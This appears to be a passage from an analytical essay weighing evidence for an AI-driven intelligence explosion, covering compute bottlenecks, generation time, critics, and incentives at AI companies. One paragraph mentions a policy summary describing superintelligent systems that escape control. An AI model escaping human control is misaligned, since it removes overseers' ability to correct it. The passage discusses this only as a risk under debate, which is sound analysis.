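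Computing power could also be a bottleneck, because researchers need it to run experiments. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson suggest that more efficient algorithms would let researchers run more experiments with the same computing power. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, note that if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for both and don't remove the bottleneck by themselves. The limited evidence suggests that a software-driven explosion would then be impossible, but nobody knows whether experiments have to grow this way.

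Ord questions the equations' assumption that improvement is continuous, since in practice a developer has to build one system before it can help build the next. He calls the time each round takes the *generation time*. Frontier training runs can take three months or more. If nobody could shorten them, there would be at most four generations a year, and capability could never reach infinity in a finite time, however much each generation improved.

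Progress could still be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time. Ord gives the example of a system whose rate of improvement equals *A* × log(*A*). His result therefore counts against the most extreme version of an explosion much more than against a few years of rapid acceleration. He expects such a period to end when developers can no longer reduce the generation time.

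### Applying the return test

Critics were still active when the intelligence explosion returned to AI risk arguments. Thorstad published his paper in 2024, and Narayanan and Kapoor published theirs in 2025. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists many other critiques, from doubts about growth to complaints that charismatic stories of extinction distort public attention. Chan and colleagues discuss diminishing returns, bottlenecks and slow experiments at length, and describe the evidence as mixed. People who had dropped the argument only until their critics left would have had no reason to repeat the critics' best objections.

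The evidence has changed, but it supports less than some of the warnings suggest. There is now good evidence that AI does a substantial and growing share of AI research. The evidence that this will set off a self-sustaining acceleration is much weaker, and there is hardly any evidence that one AI will leap far ahead in days. Some of the revival also came before the best evidence. When MacAskill and Moorhouse published their paper in March 2025, AI still wrote little of Anthropic's code, and their argument relied on trends in computing power and benchmark scores.

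Most of the people giving the warnings in 2026 did not take part in the 2008 foom debate. Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom co-wrote the September paper, and MIRI had never stopped expecting a feedback loop. Christiano, who argued for a slow takeoff, also always expected AI to speed up AI research. The claim many researchers came to doubt before 2020 was that a single system would rise suddenly, and Chan and colleagues don't defend it.

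However, the public may hear a stronger claim than the one in the paper. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a one-page summary of the paper by the research organisation GovAI, keeps the millions of additional AI researchers, the superintelligent systems that escape control, and the word "preliminary". It leaves out that the evidence is mixed and that AI has not reached the threshold. Both points would matter a great deal to a policymaker deciding how drastically to respond.

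The evidence also comes from people with a stake in the answer. Clark co-wrote both the Anthropic post and the September paper that cites it, so the two are not independent evidence. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) found in interviews that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at leading AI companies. The staff may know more because they can see unpublished results, or they may have joined those companies because they already expected AI to advance quickly. Outsiders can't yet tell which, and this is one reason Chan and colleagues want governments to make companies report how much of their research AI does.

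Anthropic was valued at almost $1 trillion and was preparing to go public when it issued its June warning, according to Fortune (2026). A claim that its product may soon build its own successors could attract investors as well as alarm regulators. Fortune described the company as urging an industry-wide pause, but Favaro and Clark's statement was more conditional. They expect Anthropic to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably do the same. Anthropic would not have to act on that commitment until there is a way to verify that other developers have slowed down, which it has said it will help to develop.
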